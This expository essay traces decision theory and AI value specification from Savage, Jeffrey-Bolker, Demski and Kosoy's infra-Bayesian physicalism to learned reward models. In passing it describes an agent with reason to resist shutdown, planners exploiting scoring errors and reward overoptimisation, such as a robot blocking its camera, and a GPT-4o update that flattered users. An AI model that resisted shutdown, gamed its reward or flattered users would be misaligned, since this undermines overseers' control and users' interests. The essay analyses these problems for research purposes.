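A machine can recognise its programmers without knowing where each of their atoms is. People also make decisions using descriptions that leave out almost everything. Leonard Savage, whose theory separates outcomes from the states that help determine them, saw that this was a difficulty for his own work.

### Savage's small worlds

In Savage's theory, an act is a function f that gives an outcome f(s) for every state s, and its expected utility is

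EU(f) = Σ P(s) · U(f(s)).

*Neo-Bayesian Decision Making with Subjective Models* (Modica, 1991) collects Savage's remarks on what the states and outcomes should be. A state leaves "no relevant aspect undescribed", and an outcome can include anything that might concern the person. Anyone who lived up to this ideal would make only one decision, how to live, once and for all. Savage admitted that this was highly unrealistic. People actually decide in "small worlds", which ignore some of the distinctions between states. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella considers whether it will rain but ignores differences in share prices.

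According to *Making decisions in large worlds*, Savage used two proverbs to distinguish small worlds from large ones. You can always look before you leap in a small world, but in a large world there are some bridges that you can't cross until you come to them. Binmore (2017) notes in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* that Savage thought it would be "preposterous" to apply his theory outside a small world.

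The best act in a small world can differ from the best act in a more detailed one. Suppose the kitchen robot can get coffee from the pot with probability 0.6 or from a café with probability 0.9. If the only outcomes are coffee, worth 7, and no coffee, worth 0, the pot has an expected utility of 4.2 and the café 6.3. Now distinguish hot coffee, worth 10, from cold coffee, worth 4. Coffee from the pot is hot nine times in ten, so it is worth 9.4 on average. Coffee from the café is hot three times in ten, so it is worth 5.8. The pot now has an expected utility of 5.64 and the café 5.22, so the robot should use the pot instead. No single utility for "coffee" is right for both acts, because they lead to different mixtures of hot and cold.

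Evaluating small worlds separately can also mislead when they are connected. *Nonlinear Utility Models Arising from Unmodelled Small World Intercorrelations* shows that Savage's axioms do not justify maximising expected utility within small worlds unless the lotteries in different small worlds are independent. Suppose an ice-cream seller earns £100 on a dry day and nothing on a wet one, each with probability ½, and £x has a utility of √x. The seller can take one of two free bets, one that pays £100 if it rains or one that pays £100 if a fair coin lands heads. Considered alone, the bets are equally good. But once the seller's earnings are included, the first guarantees £100, with a utility of 10, while the second leaves the seller with nothing, £100 or £200, and an expected utility of about 8.5.

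Savage tried to define a satisfactory small world but was unhappy with his definition, because checking whether a small world met it required taking the grand world "much too seriously". *Bounded rationality and small worlds* (Grant and Quiggin, 2008) examines when a person whose awareness grows over time has an adequate small world for a given decision.

Modica instead models a person who suspects that their list of states is incomplete. This person distinguishes having coffee from choosing an act that leads to coffee in every state on the list. The act's value lies between the value of coffee and the value of some neutral outcome, and the more the person trusts the list, the closer it is to the value of coffee. If coffee is worth 10, the neutral outcome is worth 5 and the person's trust in the list is 0.8, the act is worth 5 + 0.8 × (10 − 5) = 9. The same doubt makes bad acts look less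 bad. If a burn is worth 0, an act that leads to a burn in every listed state is worth 1. A designer could give a machine this kind of doubt, but that would not identify the missing states.

### Giving a number to a proposition

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed a theory that needs no complete states. As London and Mohseni (2025) explain in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, acts, states and outcomes are all propositions in this theory, and the agent gives each one a probability and a utility. The agent can combine propositions with "and", "or" and "not". The only proposition without a utility is the contradiction, which can't be true.

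If A and B are incompatible, the utility of "A or B" is their average, weighted by probability:

U(A or B) = [P(A) · U(A) + P(B) · U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

Suppose a patient might recover through a drug, with probability 0.3 and utility 10, or spontaneously, with probability 0.1 and utility 6. The utility of recovery is then (0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 6) / 0.4 = 9. This is closer to 10 than to 6 because the drug is the more likely cause.

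The agent can always add detail to a proposition. Suppose recovery through the drug divides into recovery with side effects, with probability 0.1 and utility 4, and recovery without them, with probability 0.2 and utility 13. Their probability-weighted average is (0.4 + 2.6) / 0.3 = 10, so recovery through the drug still has utility 10, and recovery as a whole still has utility 9. Jeffrey and Bolker's axioms assume that every proposition divides further in this way, so the agent never reaches a complete description of a world.

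The axioms are conditions on preferences, from which probabilities and values are then derived. One axiom requires the value of "A or B" to lie between the values of A and B. Another makes it possible to compare probabilities. Suppose two incompatible propositions are both worth 10, and each is joined by "or" to a third that has probability 0.2 and is worth 0. If the first has probability 0.3, its combination with the third is worth 3/0.5 = 6. If the second has probability 0.1, its combination is worth 1/0.3, or about 3.3. Two equally good propositions are therefore equally probable exactly when their combinations with the third are equally good, and the axiom requires the result of this test to be the same whichever third proposition the agent uses.

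Under the averaging rule, the utility of recovery depends on how the agent thinks it will happen. If the two probabilities in the example were swapped, recovery would be worth (0.1 × 10 + 0.3 × 6) / 0.4 = 7 instead of 9. A designer who assigns recovery a utility of 9 is therefore also making an assumption about the drug. A proposition's utility stops depending on beliefs only when the proposition is a concern, meaning that it settles everything the agent cares about, because further detail then doesn't change the utility. So a designer has to identify the concerns but doesn't have to describe complete worlds.

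Another difficulty is that these utilities measure how welcome a piece of news would be. If doctors give a drug only to the sickest patients, the news that somebody is taking it is bad, even if the drug helps everyone who takes it. An agent that chose whichever act would be the best news might withhold the drug. A theory of choice needs some way to distinguish what an act causes from what it only indicates. London and Mohseni see the framework's ability to represent rival answers to this problem as an advantage.

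### Demski's case against "reductive utility"

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski uses Jeffrey and Bolker's theory to reject a view that he calls reductive utility. It has three tenets:

1. The possibilities an agent has beliefs about are, more or less, the possible physical configurations of the universe.
2. The agent's preferences are a function from these worlds to numbers.
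3. A program can compute this function.

Demski objects that the second tenet leaves no room for moral uncertainty once the agent knows all the physical facts. The tenet also requires the utility function to identify high-level things in low-level descriptions. If the world consists of quarks and the agent values beauty, the function has to contain a beauty detector that works on quarks. Demski would rather start with the agent, which infers both tables and quarks from experience and can have preferences about either. He finds it hard to believe that people have a utility function, but much easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions.

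The third tenet is more restrictive than it looks, because it forces the utility function to be continuous. Suppose an endless string of digits describes a world, and a program must compute the world's utility to within 1. The program has to stop eventually, so it reads only finitely many digits. It gives the same answer for every world that begins with those digits, so the utilities of these worlds can differ by at most 2. Wyeth and Hutter require the same continuity of utility functions over histories.

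The utility function in the procrastination paradox violates this condition. You get a utility of 10 if you press a button on any day, and −10 if you never press it. You can always wait another day without losing utility, as long as you eventually press the button. In the string that describes the world, a 1 marks the day you press it and every other digit is 0. However many zeros a program has read, a 1 may still follow, so the utility could be either 10 or −10. Therefore no program can compute this function to within 1.

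Demski points out that an agent can still act on these preferences, because it needs only a probability that it will press the button. Suppose it initially gives a probability of ¼ to pressing on day 1, ⅛ to day 2, 1/16 to day 3 and so on, which leaves ½ for never. Each day without a press lowers its expected utility:

| Days without pressing | Probability of ever pressing | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
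| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | −3.3 |
| 2 | 1/5 | −6 |
| 5 | 1/33 | −9.4 |

Pressing now is worth 10, so the agent does so immediately. At no point does it have to evaluate an endless world.

Demski does not claim to have solved the paradox, which returns when waiting has some benefit. Suppose pressing today earns 10, pressing tomorrow earns 10.5, and never pressing earns −10. An agent that is 99% sure it will press tomorrow, and gives the other 1% to never pressing, values waiting at 0.99 × 10.5 − 0.01 × 10 = 10.295, so it waits. If the reward keeps rising by small amounts and the agent remains sure enough that it will press the next day, it will wait forever and get −10.

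Demski prefers to work with logical induction, a theory of how to hold beliefs about questions that computation may never settle. It requires only that the agent not be too easy to exploit through bets. Under it, an agent can coherently keep believing that it will stop procrastinating even though it never will. Demski regards this as a possible alignment problem, since people might strongly object to a machine that behaved this way.

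### Kosoy's reply

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, reviewed *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* and found the case for Jeffrey and Bolker's framework weak. She agrees that an agent shouldn't have to change its utility function's domain whenever its theory of physics improves, but she thinks the framework offers only a hint of a solution. Somebody would still have to explain what language the propositions are in and how observations change their values, and then prove that the result gives useful guidance.

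Kosoy also thinks that designers can keep utility functions, and her theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, is meant to solve the ontology problem with one. In the discussion of Demski's essay, she suggested defining the function in whatever ontology the goal belongs to, such as one that contains people. When the agent learned about atoms, it would add them to its account of how people and other large things behave, and the function would still take people as its input. Demski answered that people's values may move between several ontologies, and that reconciling them might be endless philosophical work. He also doubted that anyone could easily write down a model of a person. Kosoy replied that she meant only that such a model exists.

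She is more sceptical about uncomputable utility functions, doubting that anyone needs them and noting that with discontinuous ones there may be no best policy. She also shows that Demski's method does not always work. Suppose somebody picks a computer program at random, and the button is pressed on day n if the program halts after n steps. The agent can calculate the probability that the button is pressed by any given day by running programs for that many steps. But no algorithm can calculate the probability that it is ever pressed, because that is the probability that a random program halts, so the agent's expected utility is uncomputable too.

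Demski later admitted that he had set up a "false dichotomy" for illustration. He had wanted to argue separately that beliefs can be about events instead of worlds, that utilities can be too, and that uncomputable utility functions then seem less strange. Kosoy's criticism does not refute the first two points. An agent can choose well between treatments by comparing propositions, and her reply does not show that it must evaluate a complete world first. The third point holds only for agents whose beliefs make the estimates computable, and it matters little for goals with a deadline.

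Her objection about language is the most serious one for a designer. An agent that assigned a value to "there is a diamond in the vault" would not have to revise that value just because it discovered quantum physics. But the sentence must still refer to the same stone after the discovery, and the averaging rule can't ensure that, because it relates the values of propositions to one another, not propositions to things. Kosoy's alternative needs the same connection, since a machine can't use a function of people unless it can find people in its model.

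### When two outcomes are different

The designer has to decide which differences between outcomes to express in any language they choose. Savage's theory requires an outcome to be equally good in every state, so some descriptions are too coarse. "Having an umbrella" is too coarse because an umbrella is worth more in the rain. Modica suggests "getting pleasantly wet" as a proper outcome, which could come from a cold shower in hot weather or a hot shower in cold weather.

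Descriptions can also be too fine. The philosopher John Broome gives the example of Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him, and prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But given a choice between mountaineering and home, he goes mountaineering, because staying at home would be cowardly. His preferences are circular unless staying at home after turning down Rome counts as a different outcome from staying at home after turning down mountaineering. However, if any difference can make two outcomes distinct, every pattern of behaviour maximises some utility function.

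Broome treats outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If cowardice is a reason to avoid staying at home, Maurice's two evenings at home are different outcomes. By the same test, two outcomes are different if a patient agreed to an operation in one but not in the other, but normally not if only the number on the hospital bed differs.

This seems the right way to draw the line, but it requires a judgement about which preferences are rational, and that judgement doesn't follow from the axioms of decision theory. A designer who applies Broome's test must already know what matters about an operation, and may never finish the list. Modica quotes a letter in which Savage told the economist Robert Aumann that an ultimate analysis of outcomes might seem desirable, "but probably it does not exist".

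### States and outcomes built from choices

*Constructive Decision Theory* (Blume, Easley and Halpern, 2009) starts with a person's preferences between simple programs, such as "if it is morning, then make coffee, else make tea", without assuming any states or outcomes. The programs contain primitive choices, such as making coffee, and tests, which are yes-or-no questions about the world. The paper proves that if the person's preferences satisfy a condition called cancellation, there are states, outcomes, probabilities and utilities for which the person prefers one program to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. If the person can't compare every pair of programs, the theorem may need several sets of probabilities or utilities.

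Cancellation concerns lists of programs that lead to the same collection of primitive choices in every circumstance. For example, take these two lists:

- "coffee in the morning, otherwise tea", and "tea in the morning, otherwise coffee";
- "always coffee", and "always tea".

Each list gives you one coffee and one tea, whatever the time of day. So if you like the first program on the first list at least as much as "always coffee", you must like "always tea" at least as much as the other program on that list. A person who broke this rule would prefer one list to the other item by item, although both give the same drinks.

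The theorem does not produce a unique utility function. Suppose you rank "always coffee" first, then coffee only in the morning, then coffee only later, and "always tea" last. This ranking fits any probability of morning above ½ and any utilities that place coffee above tea. Blume and colleagues add that talk of beliefs and desires makes sense here only if something outside the theory justifies the chosen outcomes.

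This approach can represent framing effects. In an experiment by McNeil and colleagues, people chose between surgery and radiation therapy for lung cancer. Some read that 90 of 100 surgery patients lived through the period after the operation, and others read that 10 of the 100 died. The other figures were equivalent too, but 18% of the first group chose radiation, compared with 44% of the second. Blume and colleagues treat "90 live" and "10 die" as separate tests, which a person may or may not recognise as equivalent. A utility function over worlds can't distinguish them, because they are true in the same worlds.

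Bjorndahl and Halpern (2021), in *Language-based Decisions*, also use sentences to describe what an act achieves. Their acts have the form "make φ true", where φ might be "the minimum wage is $15". This leaves open whether businesses will close or jobs disappear. Their theorem treats the agent as if it expected the closest state in which φ is true, where closeness is derived from the agent's preferences. If two agents differ on which state is closest, "make it true that nobody has the disease" can mean to one that the patients are well and to the other that they are dead.

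This is closer to how people give instructions than a list of particle positions is. But both theorems assume a chooser whose preferences are already coherent, while a designer is trying to create such a chooser. The theorems also take the language as given. Blume and colleagues give the example of a person who buys Google shares but has no way to express that Google is a good investment. They leave the question of how an agent acquires new tests to future work.

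### When an unforeseen outcome appears

Several theories describe how an agent's probabilities and utilities should change when it becomes aware of something new. Dietrich (2018), in *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness*, imagines a planner deciding where on an island to build a nuclear power plant. The planner might never have thought of a tsunami, or might have thought of one without considering which direction it could come from. An agent's outcomes can likewise leave something out entirely or include it without distinguishing the forms it could take.

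Dietrich proves that an agent satisfies six axioms exactly when it maximises expected utility at each level of awareness and follows three rules in moving between them:

- For outcomes that survive the change, the agent may multiply all the utilities by one positive number and add one constant.
- The probabilities of events that survive keep the same ratios to one another.
- Enough probabilities, representing objective risks, never change.

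Suppose a doctor assigns probabilities of 0.3 to recovery through a drug, 0.1 to spontaneous recovery and 0.6 to no recovery, with utilities of 10, 6 and 0. The doctor then learns of a fourth possibility, that the patient recovers but loses a year of memories, and assigns it a probability of 0.2. The old probabilities shrink to 0.24, 0.08 and 0.48. The old utilities may stay the same or become, for example, 21, 13 and 1, but they can't become 10, 8 and 0, because that would change the relative sizes of the gaps between them.

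In 2013, the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule much like the second one, called reverse Bayesianism, for agents that discover new acts, outcomes or links between the two. Dietrich reports that only the probabilities change in their model. He finds that utilities sometimes have to change too, because no choice of scale keeps them all fixed through every change of awareness.

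Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson ask what an agent should expect before the discovery. Two of their principles, as London and Mohseni summarise them, are that an agent's present probability should equal the average of the probabilities it expects to have after becoming aware of more, and that it should not expect its ranking of options to change. Under the first principle, if the doctor thinks reading a new study is equally likely to raise the probability of recovery to 0.6 or lower it to 0.2, the doctor's present probability should be 0.4.

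London and Mohseni apply similar reasoning to values. In their example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange and see no advantage in sharing it over fighting for it. They then notice that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. "Share the orange" now covers two options, one better for both than they had thought and one worse. Suppose sharing was worth 0 to each of them, and the two options, equally likely beforehand, are worth 5 and −5. The average is still 0, but they can now choose the option worth 5. London and Mohseni prove that, under fairly general conditions, pausing to refine one's values in this way has positive expected utility.

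The arborist can look at the two options and know which is better, but a machine using a utility function that somebody else wrote may have no way to tell. If its designer gave "coffee" a utility of 10 and the machine discovers that half of all coffee has no caffeine, the averaging rule allows 10 for each kind, but also 20 for ordinary coffee and 0 for decaffeinated, or 0 for ordinary and 20 for decaffeinated. When the machine discovers a wholly new outcome, there is no average to limit the utility it can assign. Dietrich's rules preserve the relative values of the doctor's first three outcomes but leave open whether recovering without a year of memories is better or worse than remaining ill.

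## Utility over computations

Discovering a new outcome would be less of a problem if the utility function's domain already covered everything the agent could discover. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel tried to find such a domain in infra-Bayesian physicalism, the theory Kosoy had in mind when she disagreed with Demski. They define utility over which programs the world runs and what those programs output. An agent can ask about both whether it describes the world in terms of atoms or later in terms of quantum fields.

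The proposal depends on what *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) calls computationalist metaphysics, the view that a thing exists if the universe runs a certain computation anywhere, in any way. The computation doesn't require a computer. Someone who lays 63 tiles in seven rows of nine has made the world compute 7 × 9, and so has someone who works it out in their head.

### A joint belief about programs and physics

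Each of the agent's hypotheses covers two sets. The first, Φ, contains the possible physical states or histories of the world, and each hypothesis can describe these in its own terms, such as tennis balls or quantum fields. The second, Γ, contains "computational universes", each of which lists an output for every program under consideration. The agent can't work out every output, so it doesn't know which list is correct. A program that never finishes gets an invented output, which is harmless because no observation could contradict it.

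A hypothesis is a joint belief about Φ and Γ, so it can link them. For example, an agent that runs a program on a reliable computer knows that the number on the screen will match the program's output, even if it doesn't yet know the number.

Φ can't be the domain of the utility function, because Φ varies between hypotheses. The designer could require every hypothesis to include a translation from its physical states into paperclips or people, but Kosoy and Appel think this would let in absurd hypotheses. In the interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy told Filan that agents that think in terms of camera pixels already have this problem. "When every pixel is black, a constant of nature changes" takes only a few more words than ordinary physics, so an agent like AIXI would take seriously the possibility that throwing a towel over its camera changes the constant. Stated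 in terms of physics, such a law would be very long, because a camera is a complicated arrangement of particles. If every hypothesis came with a translation into paperclips, "when every paperclip is red, the constant doubles" would be similarly short.

### Which programs the world runs

The theory uses the bridge transform to work out, from a joint belief, which programs the physical world runs. To determine whether the world runs a program, the transform checks whether the world would look different if the program had a different output.

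In a toy example, the universe contains one lamp, which is either green or red. The only program, P, tests whether 2,047 is prime and outputs 1 for yes and 0 for no. The agent hasn't worked out the answer.

| How the lamp behaves | Chance of green if P outputs 1 | Chance of green if P outputs 0 | Highest probability that P isn't running |
|---|---|---|---|
| It always shows P's output | 100% | 0% | 0 |
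| It shows P's output 90% of the time | 90% | 10% | 0.2 |
| A coin toss decides its colour | 50% | 50% | 1 |

The last column gives the overlap between the two cases. In the middle row, the smaller of the two chances of green is 0.1, and the smaller of the two chances of red is also 0.1, so the overlap is 0.2. A lamp that is right 90% of the time behaves like one that shows P's output with probability 0.8 and otherwise follows a coin toss, since 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.

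The transform also gives the set of outputs that the physical world leaves open. Since 2,047 is 23 × 89, the true output is 0. If the lamp always shows the output, the world leaves open only {0}. If the lamp follows a coin, it leaves open {0, 1}. The utility function takes as its input the true output together with this set. With a single program, its whole domain has four items:

- P outputs 0, and the world runs it: (0, {0})
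- P outputs 1, and the world runs it: (1, {1})
- P outputs 0, and the world doesn't run it: (0, {0, 1})
- P outputs 1, and the world doesn't run it: (1, {0, 1})

The lamp doesn't appear in any of these, so the agent could replace it with electrons or anything else without changing the domain. The domain doesn't depend on sensors either, so a person and a machine with different sensors can have the same utility function. If their utility functions took observations as input, the domains would differ.

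The agent uses the same test to find itself in the world. It knows its own program, which takes a history of observations and returns an action. To check whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room, the agent asks whether the world would look different if its program responded to a red room by raising the left hand rather than the right. If so, the world runs the agent's program with a red room as input.

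### Why a single probability distribution fails

Suppose a coin toss decides the lamp's colour and the agent gives P's two outputs a probability of ½ each. P shouldn't count as running. But under the bridge transform, a program counts as not running only if the agent could move all the probability to either output, leave the physical world as it is, and still have a belief that its hypothesis allows. A hypothesis that is a single distribution allows only ½ and ½, so P counts as running, and so would nearly every other program.

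Kosoy and Appel therefore use sets of probability distributions. A set that includes every probability from 0 to 1 for each output passes the test, because it contains both extremes. Such a set represents Knightian uncertainty, the economists' term for having no particular probability to assign. The agent ranks each option by the lowest expected utility that any distribution in the set gives it.

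Kosoy had developed this way of reasoning earlier, for agents that can't fully describe their surroundings. In an example she discussed with Filan, an agent sees a 0 or a 1 each day. It has a correct hypothesis about the even days and assumes that the odd days are like fair coin tosses. If two-thirds of the odd days are in fact 0, this mistake can stop it from learning the truth about the even days. If the agent uses a set of distributions instead, it doesn't have to assume anything about the odd days. An agent that is part of the world it describes can never contain a complete description of that world, because the world is larger than the agent.

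### A paperclip, a patient and a canyon nobody sees

The designer defines a paperclip goal by picking a theory of physics in which "paperclip" has a definition and writing a program that simulates that physics. Utility is high when the world runs this simulation from a starting point that leads to many clips. A steel clip on a desk counts if its behaviour depends on the program's outputs in the way the lamp's colour did. AIXI-atomic ignored a diamond ring because the ring wasn't represented in the right format. A physicalist agent could count the ring even in a quantum universe, as long as that universe still runs the chemistry in which the designer defined diamond.

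Kosoy and Appel don't know how to extend this to a theory of physics that involves chance. I'm also unsure how closely the world has to follow an outdated theory to run it, because a simulation of classical atoms would get many details of a real ring wrong.

Even if that can be settled, a utility function over computations values a simulated clip as much as a steel one. Kosoy accepts this, and told Filan that committing to computationalism means "there is no difference between a thing and a simulation of the thing". Filan imagined a quantum world that simulates a classical one, and a classical world that simulates a quantum one. The agent can't prefer one to the other, because both run the same programs. The goal of having clips hold paper together can be stated over computations only if the program also includes the office, the paper and the person who reads it. A simulation of the whole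 office would then satisfy that goal.

A person's health fits this approach better. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* treats an experience as a program that describes a person's neurons and takes their sensory inputs. If a patient is in pain, the world runs that program with painful inputs, whether or not anyone is watching. Consent can also be included, because Kosoy allows programs that represent several people and how they interact. But a family that wants a patient cured would probably not accept a healthy simulation in a data centre. Nobody can write the program for a person, either. The coffee question therefore remains, except that somebody now has to supply "you have coffee" as code.

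Unlike a utility function over observations, one over computations can value a canyon that nobody will ever see, because the rock and the light run a program whether or not anyone visits. But if a computer elsewhere simulates the canyon exactly, filling the real canyon with rubble loses no utility, because the same program is still running. Someone who values the canyon for its shapes and colours might accept that, but a utility function over computations cannot express the preference of someone who values it as a wild place that nobody made.

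### Why two exact copies count once

The input records whether the world determines a program's output, but not how many times. If a second lamp also shows P's output, the set is still {0}. For the same reason, a thousand identical simulations of a happy afternoon have the same utility as one.

Kosoy defended this to Filan with the example of an AI that runs on two servers in separate rooms, which most people would call two copies. If both servers are moved into one room, there still seem to be two. The servers could then be replaced with one computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors from cosmic rays, or with one that has thicker wires. She sees no principled place to stop counting two and start counting one, and concludes that the number of copies isn't well defined.

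I find this only partly convincing, because the number of copies can be unclear in some cases and clear in others. Someone can think it is worse for two identical people to be in pain than for one, and still admit that redundant hardware is a borderline case. But a designer who wanted to count copies would need a rule for borderline cases, and Kosoy is right that there isn't an obvious one.

The rule affects ordinary goals less than it may seem to. Two patients have different memories and bodies, so they are different programs. Two identical clips can count as two if the utility function refers to a program that simulates the whole warehouse, because a warehouse with two clips is a different computation from a warehouse with one.

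### The monotonicity principle

In the original theory, the agent can be sure that a program is running but never that it isn't, because any physics the agent knows might be a rough summary of something finer, where the program might be running. So when a coin toss decides the lamp's colour, the bridge transform allows both that P is running and that it isn't.

This restricts what the agent can want, because it plans for the worst case. Suppose one program is a patient's day in comfort and another is the same patient's day in pain. A designer might choose the utilities in the second column below. The third column gives the lowest utility once the agent allows for unseen programs that might also be running.

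| Programs known to be running | Intended utility | Utility in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −10 |
| Pain only | −10 | −10 |
| Comfort only | 10 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

The agent acts on the third column. It gains nothing by relieving the pain, since "both" is no worse than "comfort only" and "pain only" is no worse than "neither". It would gain by leaving the patient in pain and simulating a comfortable one. These rankings follow the monotonicity principle that running more programs can never make things worse, if we set aside differences in their outputs.

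For an agent that cares only about its own experiences, death must then be the worst outcome, which gives it a reason to resist being switched off. For any other agent, the worst outcome is the end of everything it cares about, so a world of pure torment can't be worse than an empty one. Kosoy told Filan that the principle was the "weirdest and most controversial" part of the framework.

She and Appel considered that people may not be perfect physicalists, that the mathematics may be wrong, or that people who prefer death to suffering may really expect some kind of afterlife. They were also open to accepting the principle. They argued that a machine under this restriction would usually still do nearly what its user wanted, because the choice between a terrible world and none should rarely arise. But they noted that a machine serving several people might build Alice and Bob a separate world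 each and ignore atrocities against a copy of Bob in Alice's world. The patient's case suggests that the problem could be more common than they thought, since medicine is largely about stopping things that are already happening.

### What the non-monotonic version changes

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* replaces the original bridge transform with a "conservative" one. Roughly, the new transform treats a program as not running unless the hypothesis implies that it must be running. When a coin toss decides the lamp's colour, P counts as not running. The agent can then use the second column of the table, and it has a reason to relieve the pain.

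An agent whose utility function counts pain as a bad computation also has a reason not to simulate pain in detail. If it simulated a patient's whole brain to predict how an operation would feel, it would run the program it wanted to avoid. It can instead use rough rules to predict that the operation will hurt, without reproducing the experience. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* says this caution might interfere with learning, and suggests letting the agent ignore such harm on one trusted computer.

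Narrowing a hypothesis should only rule possibilities out, which was true of the old transform but isn't true of the new, conservative one. Suppose the lamp is always red, and the agent knows nothing about P's output. The conservative transform then implies that P isn't running. If we narrow the hypothesis to the one in which P outputs 0, only one output is left, so the transform implies that P is running, although the agent had excluded this and the lamp hasn't changed. One possible defence is that the agent is part of the world, so once it knows the output, the world contains the answer. The old transform avoided the problem because it never ruled out that a program was running.

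Some earlier results may not hold without the monotonicity principle. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* uses the framework to outline an account of quantum physics in terms of computations, which matters because the utility function's domain is supposed to work under any physics. Several of the paper's proofs rely on the principle, and redoing them without it is left for future research.

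The larger gap is that nobody has yet proved that a physicalist agent of either kind will learn to do nearly as well as one that knew the truth from the start. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* describes such proofs as essential for showing that an agent is safe. The conservative transform also doesn't give the agent new evidence about what happens below the level of its physics. If the agent concludes that a patient's pain has stopped, it is still assuming that no finer process is running the same program.

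## Utility learned from examples or stated in words

After choosing a domain, a designer still needs a utility function on it, and nobody knows how to write one for a patient's health or even for a cup of coffee. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in 2022 that this will remain true for almost every goal people want to give a machine, so capable agents will have to learn their utility functions, as they learn most other things.

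Millidge had in mind agents built like AIXI, which generate plans, predict where each one leads and score the predictions with a fixed function. This design assumes what he calls a "utility oracle", which can assign a consistent value to any state of the world the agent imagines. He rejects scoring the agent's observations because they leave out whatever it isn't looking at. He also doubts that a designer could write a function of the agent's world model before knowing how that model will represent paperclips or people. Millidge admits he can't prove that writing such a function is impossible, and he makes an exception for games such as chess.

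A learned utility function is a network u_θ(x) with parameters θ. Training adjusts θ until the network's outputs match a set of examples, each pairing a situation x with a value. Millidge hopes designers could correct such a function after release by training it on more examples. He also expects it to generalize to new situations about as well as the agent's other abilities do, because the same kind of network produces both.

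The problem with the second hope is that an agent's observations constantly correct its predictions, but only people can correct its values. The kitchen robot learns from the spill when it wrongly predicts that a mug will stay upright, but if it wrongly values dishwater as highly as coffee, nothing it sees will show the mistake until somebody complains.

Millidge's main worry is that a planner works against the function that scores its plans. Finding a strange plan that the function misjudges is often easier than doing the task well, so a search for high scores tends to find the function's errors. He thinks this also limits the danger, because an agent that exploits errors will act incoherently rather than pursue some alien goal with great skill. That may be true of random errors, but many errors are systematic. For example, the simulated robot that put its hand in front of the camera had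 found a simple trick that worked every time.

Millidge suggests that the agent should not always take the plan with the highest score. If the function badly overrates 100 of a million plans, the top plan is probably one of them. If the agent instead picks at random from the best-scoring 1%, it chooses among 10,000 plans, so the chance of picking an overrated one is at most 1%. However, it will usually miss the best plan too.

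### Learning a score from comparisons

People find it hard to say that an answer deserves 7.3 out of 10, but they can usually say which of two answers is better. Developers of language models use such comparisons to train a reward model:

1. A language model writes two answers to the same request.
2. A person, or sometimes another model, picks the better one.
3. The reward model reads the request with each answer and gives each answer a number, r.
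4. Training adjusts the reward model so that its numbers predict which answers people pick.

The usual link between the numbers and the choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Suppose someone asks whether they can stop taking their heart tablets. Answer A tells them to speak to their doctor first, and answer B tells them to go ahead. If the reward model scores A at 2 and B at 0.5, the difference is 1.5, and the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−1.5), or about 0.82. Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's choice. If the person picks A, the penalty is −ln 0.82, or about 0.2. If the person picks B, it is −ln 0.18, or about 1.7, and training moves the two scores closer together.

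This formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to both changes nothing. Since people compare answers to the same request, the data also don't determine whether a good answer about tablets should score higher than a good answer about coffee. The formula can't distinguish indifference from disagreement, because the best fit gives two answers the same score whether everyone finds them equally good or half the judges strongly prefer one and half strongly prefer the other.

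Once developers have a reward model, they train the language model to write answers that score highly. The reward model then acts as a utility function whose domain is a set of texts. For an agent that uses a computer, the text may be a transcript of its commands and their results. Words have an advantage over atoms as a domain because people could still use the word "diamond" after physicists replaced classical atoms with quantum fields. But the reward model gets the same input from "I have put a cup of coffee on your desk" whether or not there is any coffee. The developers can attach a photograph or let the reward model run checks, which improves the evidence but reintroduces the problems of scoring observations.

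### What happens when a score is pursued too far

Researchers can't ask people to judge millions of answers to find out when a reward model goes wrong. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton therefore used one large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, then either selected answers that the smaller models scored highly or trained a language model to produce them. At first, both the large model's scores and the smaller models' scores rose. With more optimisation, the large model's scores fell while the smaller models' scores continued to rise.

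One of their methods is to generate n answers and keep the one that the smaller model likes best. Let d measure how far this selection departs from the language model's ordinary answers, with d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n. Gao and colleagues found that the large model's score, relative to its starting point, follows

R = d × (α − β × d),

where α and β depend on the reward model. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the results are:

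| Answers to choose from | d | Score from the model that plays the people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Choosing from 60,000 answers is worse here than choosing from 10. Larger reward models and more comparisons delay the decline, but the developer still has to know when to stop, and can't tell from the smaller model's own score.

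A developer can also collect new comparisons as the language model changes. Lorenz Wolf, Robert Kirk and Mirco Musolesi tested this in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) by repeatedly training a language model against a reward model, gathering judgements of the new answers and retraining the reward model. Over-optimisation tended to shrink over the rounds as the reward model came closer to the true preferences, which supports Millidge's hope that designers can correct a learned function. But each round brought smaller gains, and language models that had over-optimised early often failed to recover unless the researchers restarted them from the original model.

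An update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025 had a related fault. It flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had been keeping flattery in check. The ratings correctly recorded what users liked when they clicked, but OpenAI wanted answers that were good for users.

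### Asking for a cure in plain English

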